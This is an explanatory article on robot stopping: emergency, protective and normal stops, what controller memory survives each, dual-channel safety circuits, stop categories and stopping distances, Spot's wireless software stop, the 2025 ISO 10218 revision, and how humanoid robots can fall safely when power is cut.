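# Stopping a robot safely: emergency stops, pauses, shutdowns and what happens to memory

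## What a robot controls and what it remembers

An industrial robot is a machine, usually an arm, with several powered joints that a computer moves according to a program. It stops often in ordinary work, such as when a shift ends, a part jams, somebody walks too close or the electricity fails. These stops look similar from outside because the arm comes to rest each time, but some leave the computer running with its memory intact, while others switch it off and erase its recent memory.

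Suppose a robot arm is loading a pallet with 60 boxes, in five layers of twelve. It has put down 36 boxes and is carrying the 37th, the first of the fourth layer, when an operator presses pause. The arm halts in mid-air. Ten minutes later the operator presses play, and the arm sets box 37 in its corner. On another day the building loses power at the same point in the job, and the arm halts there too. After the power returns and the computer restarts, the program is still on its disk and the joint sensors can still report the arm's position, but the count of 36 boxes is lost. The robot has no camera, so it can't count the boxes on the pallet, and if it starts again at one, it will reach for a place where a box already stands.

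In *Counter Retention*, a thread on the forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, a user whose robot changes boxes after every 2,500 parts complained that the count went back to zero on restart if the robot hit an error or an operator stopped it mid-box. The user didn't mention a power cut, and one reply asked whether a line early in the program was setting the counter to zero at each start. A count can be lost because the memory holding it loses power, or because the program starts from the top and overwrites it.

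A stop has to work every time, whatever the robot is doing and even if it has unsaved data. But the way the stop works determines what the robot still has in memory afterwards, and a robot that restarts without a record of its work can be dangerous. Engineers therefore need to ensure that nothing can delay or prevent a stop, while preserving the robot's record of where it was in its task.

### From the program to the motors

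The controller is the computer and electronics that run a robot's programs and command its motors. To place box 37, it reads the count, works out the next position and layer, and converts that position into an angle for each joint. Motor drives, the power electronics that regulate current, then turn each motor towards its target angle. Sensors on the motor shafts measure the actual angles, and the controller adjusts the drives many times a second until the actual angles match the targets. Other sensors detect whether the gripper holds a box or whether the next one has arrived on the conveyor. Each joint normally has a brake. On most arms, a spring clamps the brake shut and electric current holds it open, so the joint locks when it has no power.

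*Controller KR C4 Operating Instructions* (2011), from the large German maker KUKA, describes a cabinet that houses these parts. The computer is a PC with a motherboard and a hard drive. The Power Pack converts alternating current from the mains into a high direct voltage, which Servo Packs pass on to the individual motors. A warning plate on the cabinet lists a voltage of up to 780 volts and a required wait of 180 seconds. The wait is needed because some charge remains after the power is switched off.

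The safety circuit sits between the program and the motors. It receives signals from the emergency-stop buttons, the gate in the fence and devices such as light curtains (rows of light beams that detect anyone who breaks one), and it allows or blocks current to the motors. The program cannot override it. In its manual for System Software 8.3, KUKA (2015) warns that a display reading "drives ON" does not mean that the motors are getting current. That depends on whether the safety controller has sent its enable signal.

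The robot's computer and motors have separate power supplies. In KUKA's KR C4 controller, a low-voltage unit feeds the electronics and the Power Pack feeds the motors. Both draw from the same mains connection, so a power failure in the building affects both, but the safety circuit can cut power to the motors alone. An emergency stop therefore normally leaves the computer powered. It also leaves the robot connected to the mains, so KUKA warns technicians to turn off the main switch before working on live parts.

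Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* lists the commands that an outside computer sends over the network to restart the robot after each kind of stop. These commands work only if the controller still has power. After an emergency stop, the controller accepts a command to release the brakes and another to play the program. After a safety fault, in which the arm loses all power, it accepts a command to restart the safety system and then one to power the arm on. The guide also warns programmers not to confuse two status signals. A robot "mode" of Running means only that the arm has power and its brakes are open, while a different signal shows whether a program is executing.

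### Where each memory sits

Computers keep data in two kinds of memory. Volatile memory holds its contents only while it has power. The main example is RAM, the fast memory that holds whatever the computer is currently using. Non-volatile memory, such as a flash chip or a hard disk, keeps its contents without power.

NASA's Mars rover Opportunity powered down each night to save energy and kept its data in flash memory until morning. In December 2014, after repeated computer resets and what the mission team called "amnesia" events, engineers switched the rover to a mode that didn't use flash. JPL's *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now* (2014) reported that the rover could still drive and make observations in this mode. However, it had to send each day's data to Earth before powering down, because data held in RAM was lost when the power went off.

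A factory robot keeps data that changes from second to second in RAM. This includes a marker for the next line of the program, which KUKA calls the block pointer, and the current values of the program's variables, such as the count of boxes. The programs themselves are stored in flash or on disk, along with calibration data such as the dimensions of the gripper and the location of the pallet relative to the arm. A mobile robot also saves its maps there, but a map it is still drawing exists only in RAM until the first save.

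Joint positions are a special case because the robot can measure them again. Many arms do this with encoders, sensors that read the rotation of a motor shaft. But a motor turns many times for one sweep of the joint, so the shaft's angle alone does not determine the joint's position. Some encoders therefore keep a count of whole turns in a small memory, which a battery powers while the robot is off. If the battery runs out, the controller cannot determine the arm's posture, even if every file on its disk is intact, and a technician has to move the joints to their reference marks and set the zero points again.

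A robot that learns must also keep its learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the robot acts. After training, they are stored in a file, much like a program. During training, the newest values are in RAM and the file holds the values from the last save, so a power cut erases whatever the robot has learned since then.

Programmers can partly choose which values a robot keeps after a reboot. Universal Robots' *Start program from where it was stopped*, a support article from 2015, distinguishes ordinary variables, which lose their values when the robot reboots, from "installation variables", which keep them. Its example program divides a job into five sections and records each finished section in an installation variable, so an operator can resume the next day at the first unfinished section. For palletizing, the article recommends ticking the box labelled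 "Remember traversal position between runs".

That box may do less than the article implies. In *Ability to check if a variable is initialized to a value*, a thread on the company's forum, Bush reported that variables marked to remember their last value did not always do so between shutdown and start-up. According to a reply, only installation variables are saved to disk, while the options that preserve a value between program runs keep it in RAM and so don't guarantee that it will survive a shutdown. The reply recommended constantly copying the palletizing counter, in particular, into an installation variable. This is one forum answer against the maker's own article, but it fits the label, which mentions runs but not shutdowns. A programmer who wants the number 36 to survive a night without power should probably copy it this way.

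### Five ways to stop

A pause halts the running program and keeps its state, which is everything the controller needs to resume. A protective stop comes from the robot's own safety system or from a safeguard such as a light curtain. A person starts an emergency stop to avert danger, and it stays in force until someone resets it. In an orderly shutdown, the controller saves its state and closes its files before it switches off. A power cut removes the controller's own power without warning.

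| | Motors | Computer | Volatile memory | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | At rest, usually with power on | Keeps running | Kept, with the position in the program | Unaffected |
| Protective stop | At rest; power often stays on | Keeps running | Kept; the program can usually continue from the same point | Unaffected |
| Emergency stop | Lose power, at once or after braking | Keeps running | Kept, but the program may have to start from the beginning | Unaffected |
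| Orderly shutdown | Off, brakes closed | Saves, then switches off | Lost, apart from what the controller saved first | Complete and up to date |
| Power cut | Lose power, brakes close | Goes dead | Lost | Survives as of the last save; a file may suffer damage if the cut interrupts a write |

These are the usual cases, but products within a row differ. A Universal Robots arm keeps its power during a protective stop, and its program continues from where it stopped once the operator unlocks the arm. On the KR C4, opening the safety gate triggers what KUKA calls a safety stop 1, after which the motors get no current. (The number refers to the stop category, a standard classification of how a machine brakes and when its motors lose power.) The robot's computer keeps running after either of these safeguard stops.

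Whether the motors still have power matters to anyone about to approach the robot. A paused arm may start moving on a single command, and a person outside the fence may be unable to tell whether the arm is paused or waiting for its next box. If an arm stops in automatic mode for no apparent reason, KUKA therefore forbids anyone to enter its danger zone until someone has triggered an emergency stop.

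The emergency-stop row has the least expected entry. On the arms that Universal Robots describes, the computer and its memory keep power throughout an emergency stop, but the program then restarts from the beginning. Whether the robot still has its count of 36 depends on what the program's first lines do to the counter. Those lines may well have caused the problem with the 2,500 parts.

A setting can determine what a robot remembers after an orderly shutdown. KUKA offers two ways of starting up again. After a cold start, no program is selected and the controller resets its output signals. After a start with Hibernate, the controller restores the programs, block pointer, variable contents and outputs, and the operator can resume the earlier program. Whether the robot keeps its count therefore depends on which option an expert user chose in a menu, perhaps years before.

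Products differ most in how they handle power cuts, because some controllers have backup power. When the mains fails, the KR C4 arm stops, but a battery keeps the computer running for three seconds, or one second on the compact model. KUKA can extend this to up to 240 seconds for sites with unreliable electricity. If the mains returns in time, the operator acknowledges the error messages and resumes the program. Otherwise, the controller shuts down and later starts in whichever of the two ways is set in the menu. ABB, another large maker, uses a big capacitor instead of a battery in its IRC5 controller, according to a reply on a forum for ABB's robots, and it stores just enough power for the computer.

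On other equipment, what survives a power failure depends on the hardware the buyer has installed. Controllers from the automation firm Beckhoff let a programmer mark variables to be kept, but Beckhoff's *Remanent Variables* explains that one kind needs a dedicated non-volatile memory area. The other kind is normally saved only when the software shuts down, which usually requires an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that supplies power during the failure. Without suitable memory, even marked variables are lost in a power failure. Ufactory, which makes the xArm, warns that unplugging the arm's control box from the wall may damage the file system and cause the arm to malfunction.

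A full-size KR C4 with a healthy battery therefore keeps the count through a two-second loss of mains power. A controller with no backup power loses the count unless the program has already written the number 36 to disk.

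## How a stop command reaches the motors

If an operator hits the emergency-stop button while the arm is carrying box 37, the signal goes through the safety circuit. This circuit has its own wires, which run from the button to the safety controller, a unit that only supervises safety signals, and from there to the motor drives and the joint brakes. The button therefore works even if the palletizing program has frozen.

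### Two channels that carry current

The red button has two electrical contacts under it. While the button is up, both contacts are closed, and a small current flows through each one to the safety controller along separate wires. Engineers call these two paths channels. Pressing the button opens both contacts, which stops both currents. If either current stops, the safety controller triggers a stop. Depending on the kind of stop, the drives either lose the ability to turn the motors immediately or slow the arm first. After an emergency stop, the motors produce no torque and the joint brakes are closed.

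The connection between the safety controller and the drives works the same way. A drive with a built-in safety function has an input that must receive a signal for the motor to run. *Safety subfunctions*, by the German drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, explains that an external safety controller or relay triggers the stop by disconnecting this input. The drive then stops supplying the motor with the power to generate torque.

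Each stage of this path permits motion only while it receives a signal, so a broken wire stops the robot immediately, just as pressing the button does, and someone has to repair the wire before work can continue. If pressing the button instead sent a current that stopped the robot, a broken wire or a loose plug would disable the button without anyone noticing, perhaps until somebody needed it. The drawback of requiring a continuous signal is an occasional unwanted stop.

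A short circuit is harder to detect. If a forklift crushes the cable and two wires touch, current may keep flowing to the safety controller even after the button has opened its contact. A contact can also weld shut. The second channel covers these cases, because one working channel is enough to stop the robot. The safety controller also compares the two channels, and if one opens while the other stays closed, it stops the robot and keeps it from restarting until someone fixes the fault. Without this comparison, the first fault could stay hidden for years, and the button would stop working when the other channel failed too. Many safety controllers also send short test pulses down each channel at different times to detect wires that touch.

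If each channel had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when someone pressed the button, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in a million presses. But both channels usually run to the same button, often in the same cable, and one accident can damage both. The second channel therefore reduces the risk by less than a factor of a thousand, and how much it helps depends on the safety controller finding the first fault quickly.

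The button must also have "direct opening action", according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. The force of the push separates the contacts directly, without relying on a spring, so it is likely to separate them even if they have lightly welded together.

Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* rates the company's safety functions at Performance Level d, Category 3. The performance level measures how reliable a safety function is, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). Category 3 means that the hardware has two channels and that no single fault can disable the safety function. This category is defined in ISO 13849-1 and is unrelated to the stop categories described below, which come from a different standard and do not include a category 3.

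Some makers publish failure rates for their stop functions. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the South Korean maker Doosan Robotics, lists the chance of a dangerous failure of its emergency stop as 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 4,000 years of continuous running. For the protective stop, the chance is 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 250 years. Engineers calculate such rates from the failure rates of components, assuming that the system is wired correctly and maintained.

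The German accident insurer BG RCI (2024) distinguishes the emergency stop (*Not-Halt*) from emergency switching-off (*Not-Aus*), for which it refers readers to other standards. A robot's emergency stop is meant to stop dangerous motion, while emergency switching-off disconnects the electrical supply, for instance to protect someone from a shock.

### Why the button latches

An emergency-stop button stays down after the operator lets go, until someone twists or pulls it back up. If it sprang back by itself, the operator, who might need to run to help a colleague, would have to stay and hold it down to keep the stop command active.

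The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires the stop command to continue until someone deliberately disengages the device. It also forbids a button that can latch without triggering a stop. Such a button could be down while the robot was still live, and anyone who saw it would reasonably think the robot was safe to approach.

Under the regulation, releasing the button must not start the robot, only permit a restart. In a manual for its safety controllers, ABB quotes the same rule from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. On the Universal Robots arms described earlier, the operator therefore has to release the brakes and play the program as separate steps.

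Restarting the robot takes a separate action because the person who resets the button may not know why somebody else pressed it. Say a maintenance worker stops the robot from inside the fence because a box has jammed in the gripper. A second worker sees the latched button and twists it. If the arm then resumed its path, it would move with the first worker's hands in the gripper. The separate action gives the second worker another chance to look inside the cell. The older edition of ISO 13850 also allowed a reset only where the stop had been triggered, so whoever reset it had to walk to the button and would perhaps see the problem. *Intended resetting*, by the Japanese switch maker IDEC, quotes the 2015 edition's requirement that the reset be an "intentional human action", which means a program can't do it for the operator.

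The rule for protective stops is looser. Universal Robots lets its robots either resume automatically after a safeguard stop or wait for a manual reset. The EU regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself only if this creates no hazard. A light curtain across a small opening may satisfy this, because anyone reaching through it keeps breaking the beams. At a doorway, however, someone can walk through the curtain and stand beside the arm, where they no longer break the beams, so the robot needs a manual reset or another sensor that detects the person inside.

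### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the drives use motor power to slow the machine in a controlled way, and the power goes off once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the drives slow the machine in the same way, but the power stays on and the motors hold it in position.

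A separate standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines the safety functions that carry out these stops inside a motor drive. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a guide by the German safety equipment maker Pilz, matches one stop function to each stop category. Universal Robots publishes the category it uses for each kind of stop.

| Stop category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards | Drive function | Use on Universal Robots arms |
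|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Safe torque off (STO) | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Drives slow the arm, then power goes off | Off | Safe stop 1 (SS1), ending in STO | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Drives slow the arm and hold it still | On | Safe stop 2 (SS2), ending in safe operating stop (SOS) | Safeguard stop |

Safe torque off is the simplest of these functions, and safe stop 1 depends on it. A drive turns a motor by switching current between the motor's windings many times a second, in a pattern that makes the magnetic field rotate. Safe torque off blocks this switching, so the motor can't produce the torque it needs to keep turning. According to the trade site Motion Control Tips, the function shuts off power to the motor but not to the drive. *Definitions*, from the French equipment maker Schneider Electric, adds that this saves the cost of external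 power switches and shortens the response time.

But safe torque off doesn't apply a brake, so a moving machine coasts until friction or a separate brake stops it. A heavy load on good bearings may coast for a long time. Schneider Electric describes the function as a way to prevent an unintended start rather than to stop a moving motor, and warns users to keep people away while the machine coasts and to add brakes where coasting would be dangerous. A robot arm's joint brakes can stop it, but stopping at full speed is hard on them. The South Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics warns in *Stop Category* that a category 0 stop can wear the brakes and shorten the robot's life, and advises users to avoid it unless they have no choice.

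Safe stop 1 uses the motors to slow the arm and then activates safe torque off. This is usually gentler on the machine, and with a heavy load it can be faster than coasting. However, the drives have to work properly while they slow the arm. Schneider Electric warns that on its equipment nothing monitors this braking, and that it does not work as intended in a power outage or if the drive detects an error. The company therefore tells users to add a safety device with a timer, which cuts the torque after a fixed delay whether or not the braking has worked. Some other drives monitor the deceleration and can cut the torque as soon as the arm isn't slowing fast enough.

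Safe stop 2 ends with the motors still powered. According to the article *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2*, the drive keeps comparing the motor's position with the position where it stopped, and corrects any deviation. A safety function called safe operating stop supervises this standstill. On Rainbow Robotics' arms, it triggers a category 0 stop if it detects a change of position. After a safe stop 2, work can continue as soon as the danger has passed, whereas after a category 0 or 1 stop the operator has to switch the arm's power back on.

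An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to both the older ISO 13850 summary and Rainbow Robotics' manual. These stops leave the drives unable to produce torque, so a program mistake or a wrong reading from a position sensor can't make them move the arm. After a category 2 stop, the drives are still actively holding the arm in place. If something goes wrong, the supervision will detect the movement and cut the torque, but only after the arm has moved a little. That may be acceptable when a worker reaches in to adjust a box, but it is much harder to accept when someone has pressed the emergency stop because the robot is behaving strangely, or when a rescuer is trying to free a trapped hand.

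Category 1 is allowed because the power still ends up off, which matters most, and because motor braking often stops the arm sooner or more smoothly. It relies on the drives for another fraction of a second, with the timer as a backup. This seems reasonable for most arms, but it would be a bad choice if the most likely emergency were a drive that had stopped following commands.

The EU regulation makes a similar distinction for ordinary stops. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators, the motors and other devices that move it. If the work requires the energy to stay on, the regulation calls this an "operational stop" and requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stopped state.

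Makers differ somewhat in how they use the categories. Doosan lets the user choose STO or SS1 for the emergency stop, and STO, SS1 or SS2 for a protective stop. Universal Robots' list of stop categories assigns category 0 to faults and exceeded limits, but the company also writes that these events can lead to a category 1 stop. *Stop Categories*, from the Universal Robots manual, describes the company's category 2 stops as type SS1 or SS2, which doesn't fit Pilz's matching of categories to stop types. An engineer who needs to know whether a particular arm's motors still have power should therefore check the manual for that stop and not rely on the category number alone.

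### How far the arm travels

No stop is instant. The signal needs time to reach the drives, and then the arm needs time to slow down. If the arm is moving at speed *v*, the delay before braking is *t*, and the braking then slows it at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The arm keeps moving at full speed *v* during the delay *t*, so it travels *v*·*t* before braking starts. It then slows at a constant rate *a*, stopping after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it travels another *v*²/(2*a*).

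If an arm is moving at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s, it travels 0.1 m before braking begins and another 0.25 m while it slows down, for a total of 0.35 m. Braking takes 0.5 s, so the arm comes to rest 0.6 s after the operator pressed the button. Somebody walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would cover 0.9 m in that time, which is why a light curtain has to stand some distance from the robot.

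Speed matters more than anything else in the formula, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 m/s, the same arm travels 0.2 m during the delay and 1 m while braking, so doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance, to 1.2 m. The arm stops within about 4 cm at 0.25 m/s, the highest speed that the current robot standard allows for its "reduced speed" function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a firm that sells software for machine-safety assessments.

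Category 0 and category 1 stops can both go wrong. Suppose a sliding axis has no brake and friction slows it at only 0.5 m/s². If it loses torque at 1 m/s after the usual 0.1 s delay, it travels 1.1 m and takes 2.1 s to stop. Cutting the power sooner wouldn't help much, since the axis coasts for almost all of that distance. For a category 1 stop, suppose the 1 m/s arm has a timer that cuts the torque 0.7 s after braking should have begun. If the drives fail to brake and keep the arm moving, it will have travelled 0.8 m before the timer cuts the torque and the mechanical brakes begin to slow it. A designer should set the timer only slightly longer than the normal braking time, and has to leave enough room for the arm to stop if the drives fail to brake.

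On a real arm, the deceleration varies with the load in the gripper and with the arm's posture, because a stretched arm is harder to stop than a folded one. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of the standard's first part, therefore includes an annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and clauses on functions that limit them. Universal Robots offers both limits as settings. In the example above, limiting the stopping distance to 0.2 m would mean keeping the arm below about 0.72 m/s.

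### Stopping a robot over a wireless link

A mobile robot needs a wireless stop button because it can't trail a cable from its operator. If the button sent a signal only when pressed, the robot couldn't tell whether silence meant that nothing was wrong or that the connection had failed. The broken-wire principle solves this too. The operator's device keeps sending messages that permit the robot to run, and the robot stops when they cease. The EU regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it detects no such validation signal within a specified time.

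Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how the emergency stop works on Spot, the American company's four-legged robot. A program first sends the robot a configuration, which lists the devices that must stay in contact and how often each must check in. Each device, called an endpoint, might be a laptop whose screen shows a stop button. The endpoints then register with the robot and begin sending check-in messages. Spot allows power to its motors only if it has a valid configuration, every listed endpoint has registered, every endpoint's latest check-in permits power, and no check-in is overdue.

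Each check-in carries one of three stop levels. "NONE" permits motor power but doesn't switch the motors on. "CUT" removes power at once, while "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. If an endpoint misses its deadline, Spot turns off motor power. Sending a new configuration removes all registered endpoints, and Spot then behaves as though it had received a "CUT" command. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* therefore advises turning off the motors before changing the configuration.

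A check-in has to prove that the endpoint is still responding. If any message would do, a faulty program or network device that kept repeating an old message could keep the robot running long after the operator's program had crashed. Spot therefore includes a number, the challenge, in each reply, and the endpoint's next check-in must contain the challenge along with its one's complement. To form the one's complement, the endpoint changes every 1 in the binary number to 0 and every 0 to 1. With eight bits, for example:

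| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Challenge from the robot | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Response from the endpoint | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 |

The robot can check the answer by adding the two numbers, which gives eight 1s if the answer is right. A wrong answer doesn't stop the robot at once, but it doesn't reset the countdown either, so an endpoint that keeps answering wrongly will time out as if it had sent nothing. An endpoint's first check-in always fails the test because the robot hasn't yet given it a challenge to answer, and Boston Dynamics tells programmers to ignore that error. Anyone could do the calculation, so a correct answer shows only that the endpoint is still responding and doesn't protect against an attacker.

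The timeout determines how quickly Spot reacts to a lost connection. If the timeout is 3 s and the laptop's Wi-Fi fails just after a check-in, while Spot is walking at 1 m/s, Spot could walk another 3 m before it turned off the motors. In the stopping-distance formula, *t* is now 3 s instead of 0.1 s. As a further precaution, Boston Dynamics suggests sending short movement commands and renewing them repeatedly, so that Spot stops walking when the commands run out. With half-second commands, Spot would stop walking well before the timeout expired.

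A shorter timeout shortens this distance but makes a brief network dropout more likely to stop the robot. A programmer can set a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds for one special endpoint, whose communications the robot's firmware verifies. With that setting, a lost connection would have no practical effect for about 18 hours.

Pressing a wired stop button opens the contacts however busy the computers are. Pressing a button on a laptop screen only tells a program to send a message. The laptop's operating system has to run that program, the network has to deliver the message, and software on the robot has to act on it. If any of these fails, the timeout should still stop the robot, but the operator can't be sure that it will stop when they press the button. A laptop program might even keep answering challenges in the background while its screen is frozen, so the robot would keep receiving valid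 check-ins from a laptop whose stop button didn't work.

Engineers can build wireless stops with dedicated hardware and redundant checks, so the lack of a cable is not in itself the problem. ISO's robot standard refers to another standard, IEC 62745, for cableless control systems. Boston Dynamics calls Spot's service a "software stop" and describes it as a secondary mechanism. Spot can also have hardware stops, and a single active stop of either kind prevents the motors from powering on. Since software version 3.3, users have also been able to run the robot without the software stop, but they then need another way to stop it in an emergency.

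### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, workpieces and safeguards. In February 2025, ISO published the first major revision since 2011.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who oversees technical compliance at Universal Robots and its parent group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. She adds that much of this was already implied for careful readers, and the new edition states it explicitly. Universal Robots' own FAQ lists four named functions in the old edition and 15 in the new one. The discrepancy may come from whether variants of a function are counted separately. By either count, manufacturers now have a much longer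 list of functions to provide and test.

Part 1 has a chapter on stops, with separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. The normal stop is the main addition. IBF Solutions explains that European machinery law already required a control for ordinary stopping, and that the revised standard now calls for a safety function to perform the stop. An operator might use the normal stop at the end of a shift. It has to stop the robot safely, for example without accidentally releasing the load, and it should also make operators less tempted to use the emergency stop as an off switch.

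In Part 2, the revision also changed how reliable each stop has to be. The previous standards generally required Performance Level d with Category 3. The new edition gives each safety function its own default, which is level d for the protective stop but only level c for the emergency stop. The lower default makes sense if there are other safeguards, because the emergency stop is there in case something else has failed. The EU regulation describes it as a backup that must not replace other safeguards. A light curtain, by contrast, may have to stop the robot many times a day, and a worker who reaches through it depends on it every time. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more detailed risk assessment, and makers can exceed them. Doosan rates its emergency stop at level e, the highest.

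Universal Robots notes that the new edition also requires a safety-rated interlock against an unwanted start or restart, while the old one did not explicitly require an interlock. The manufacturer therefore has to design and test the separation between resetting and starting as a safety function.

The new edition also requires a three-position enabling switch on the teach pendant, the handheld control panel for programming the robot. In manual mode, the arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position. Both letting go and squeezing harder stop the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

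These rules apply to new products, and existing robots can keep operating under their original certification. On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its current machinery directive. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume they meet the legal safety requirements the standards cover. Universal Robots plans to have its current products certified to the new edition by January 2027.

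## Robots that fall when motor power is cut

When the palletizing arm loses motor power, its joint brakes close and hold it in place, but a humanoid robot stacking the same boxes would fall over. Almost every stop described so far relies on cutting motor power as a last resort, so a robot that can't stand without power needs some other way to stop.

### What holds a robot up

A robot is statically stable if it keeps its position without power or control. Unless it is bolted to the floor, its centre of mass must be above its support area, the patch of floor that its feet or wheels enclose. Its joints must also stay in place, usually because brakes hold them. The palletizing arm meets both conditions.

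A dynamically stable robot stays up only as long as its controller keeps it balanced. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability" in a draft standard and includes both two-legged and four-legged robots in the category. The four-legged robot Spot is unlikely to tip over when it stands still, because its weight is centered well within the area between its feet, but its legs fold when the motors lose power.

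For a two-legged robot, a rough calculation shows how quickly balance goes. Treat the robot as a single mass at height *h* on top of a stiff, weightless leg. If the mass starts at rest a small distance *x*₀ to one side of the foot, gravity pulls it further out, and after time *t* its distance from the foot is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · cosh(*t*/*T*), where *T* = √(*h*/*g*)

If the mass is 0.9 m above the ground and *g* = 9.81 m/s², *T* is about 0.3 s. A 1 cm offset grows to almost 14 cm within a second, roughly the distance from the middle of a large foot to its toes.

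The same *T* determines how far ahead a walking robot must step to stop. If its mass is moving forward at speed *v*, the robot has to put a foot about *v*·*T* ahead of the mass, at a point called the capture point, so that its body comes to rest above that foot. At 1 m/s this distance is 0.3 m, an ordinary step. At 2.5 m/s it is 0.76 m, which may be further than the robot can reach.

A vertical axis, such as a slide that lifts engine blocks, is an intermediate case. It needs no balancing, but without power it drops unless a brake holds it. Industrial Technology's *Intelligent monitoring of brakes for vertical axes* explains that during a power failure a drive can slow a falling load but cannot hold it up.

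The brake is often the only thing holding the load. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that wear or oil can weaken the brake until the axis sinks or falls. Where workers reach under the axis only briefly, DGUV recommends an automatic test at least once every eight hours or shift, in which the machine applies a test load to the closed brake. Where people regularly work underneath, it calls for a second, redundant device. Even a brake that passes the test may take slightly longer than expected to stop a moving load, because the test only checks whether it can hold a stationary one. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor slows the axis and the brake only has to hold it.

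### The energy of a fall

A humanoid that weighs 80 kg and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can release at most

*m*·*g*·*h* = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 J

if it falls from a standstill on level ground. A 20 kg sack dropped from 3.6 m has the same energy. The real figure is lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some way up. If it ends up at 0.15 m, the fall releases about 590 J. Walking at 1 m/s adds only 40 J.

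How the robot falls matters as much as the total energy. If it topples stiffly, like a uniform pole 1.8 m tall, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, 1.8 m from its feet. If it folds up over two seconds instead, its joints can absorb the energy at an average of about 350 watts, and it lands roughly where it stood.

Some humanoid robots now weigh close to 90 kg, and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that one that loses power could "fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers told Mint in 2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed anyone.

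### Ways to come down

Boston Dynamics' Spot robot has two stop commands, CUT and SETTLE_THEN_CUT. CUT turns off motor power immediately, and Boston Dynamics warns that this makes the robot drop. Once the command arrives, only the power switch has to work. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot sit down before cutting power. This requires a place to sit, and the battery, leg motors, joint and balance sensors and walking software must all keep working until Spot has sat down. Boston Dynamics recommends SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible.

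Damped joints need less software. In Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for a four-legged robot called RBQ, the red button on the robot's back puts every joint into "High Damping". A damped joint resists movement with a torque that grows with its speed:

τ = −*b*·ω

where ω is the joint's speed and *b* sets how strongly it resists. A joint that isn't moving gets no torque, so the robot can't hold a pose, but its body sinks slowly instead of dropping. RBQ also ignores position and torque commands in this state, so a fault in the walking software can't make it take another step.

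Engineers can damp a robot's joints in two ways. The drives can calculate the torque from each joint's measured speed, which requires power and a working sensor. They can also connect each motor's windings to one another, so that the turning motor generates a current that slows it without outside power. With either method, the robot may still topple if it was leaning or moving fast.

The Emergency button in RBQ's app cuts power to all the motors, which makes it a harder stop than the robot's red button. Someone used to industrial arms might expect the opposite. The legs don't lock afterwards, and Rainbow Robotics warns that the robot can slide or roll on stairs, slopes and slippery floors. People should therefore check the robot's posture and the floor before approaching.

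The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot, 4NE1, that weighs 80 kg, the same as the robot in the energy calculation. The company's founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot is meant to try to recover its balance and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself like an imploding building. To do this, the robot has to detect the fault, and enough of its other joints have to respond to fold the body inwards. Reger was describing his own company's product. Even if the collapse works with one failed knee, it may not work when all the motors lose power.

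Research suggests that controlling a fall reduces the impact. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, to fall. Going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with impacts above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls, and its trained protective movements reduced peak contact force by 68.3% compared with continuing to try to walk.

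However, these experiments measured damage to the robot. *SafeFall*'s robot extends an arm to absorb the impact, and that arm could hit somebody standing next to it. Padding, by contrast, needs no power or software. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested padding on a humanoid in falls caused by slipping, obstacles and loss of power, and the robot fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage.

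A wheeled base can avoid the problem. Dexmate, a company in California, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in the base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint that the robot "will not fall". Keeping the weight low also helps during hard braking. A robot starts to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds *g*·*b*/*h*, where *b* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. If *b* is 0.3 m and *h* is 0.9 m, the limit is 3.3 m/s². If *h* is only 0.3 m, the limit is 9.8 m/s², and the tyres would probably skid first.

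To stay safe without power, such a robot needs working brakes on its arms and, on a ramp, on its wheels, but it doesn't need a computer. Qin's promise depends on the load, though, because a heavy box at the end of a raised arm moves the centre of mass up and outwards. A robot that balances on two wheels still falls without power, and ISO's draft covers it along with walking robots.

### When the fault is in the balance system

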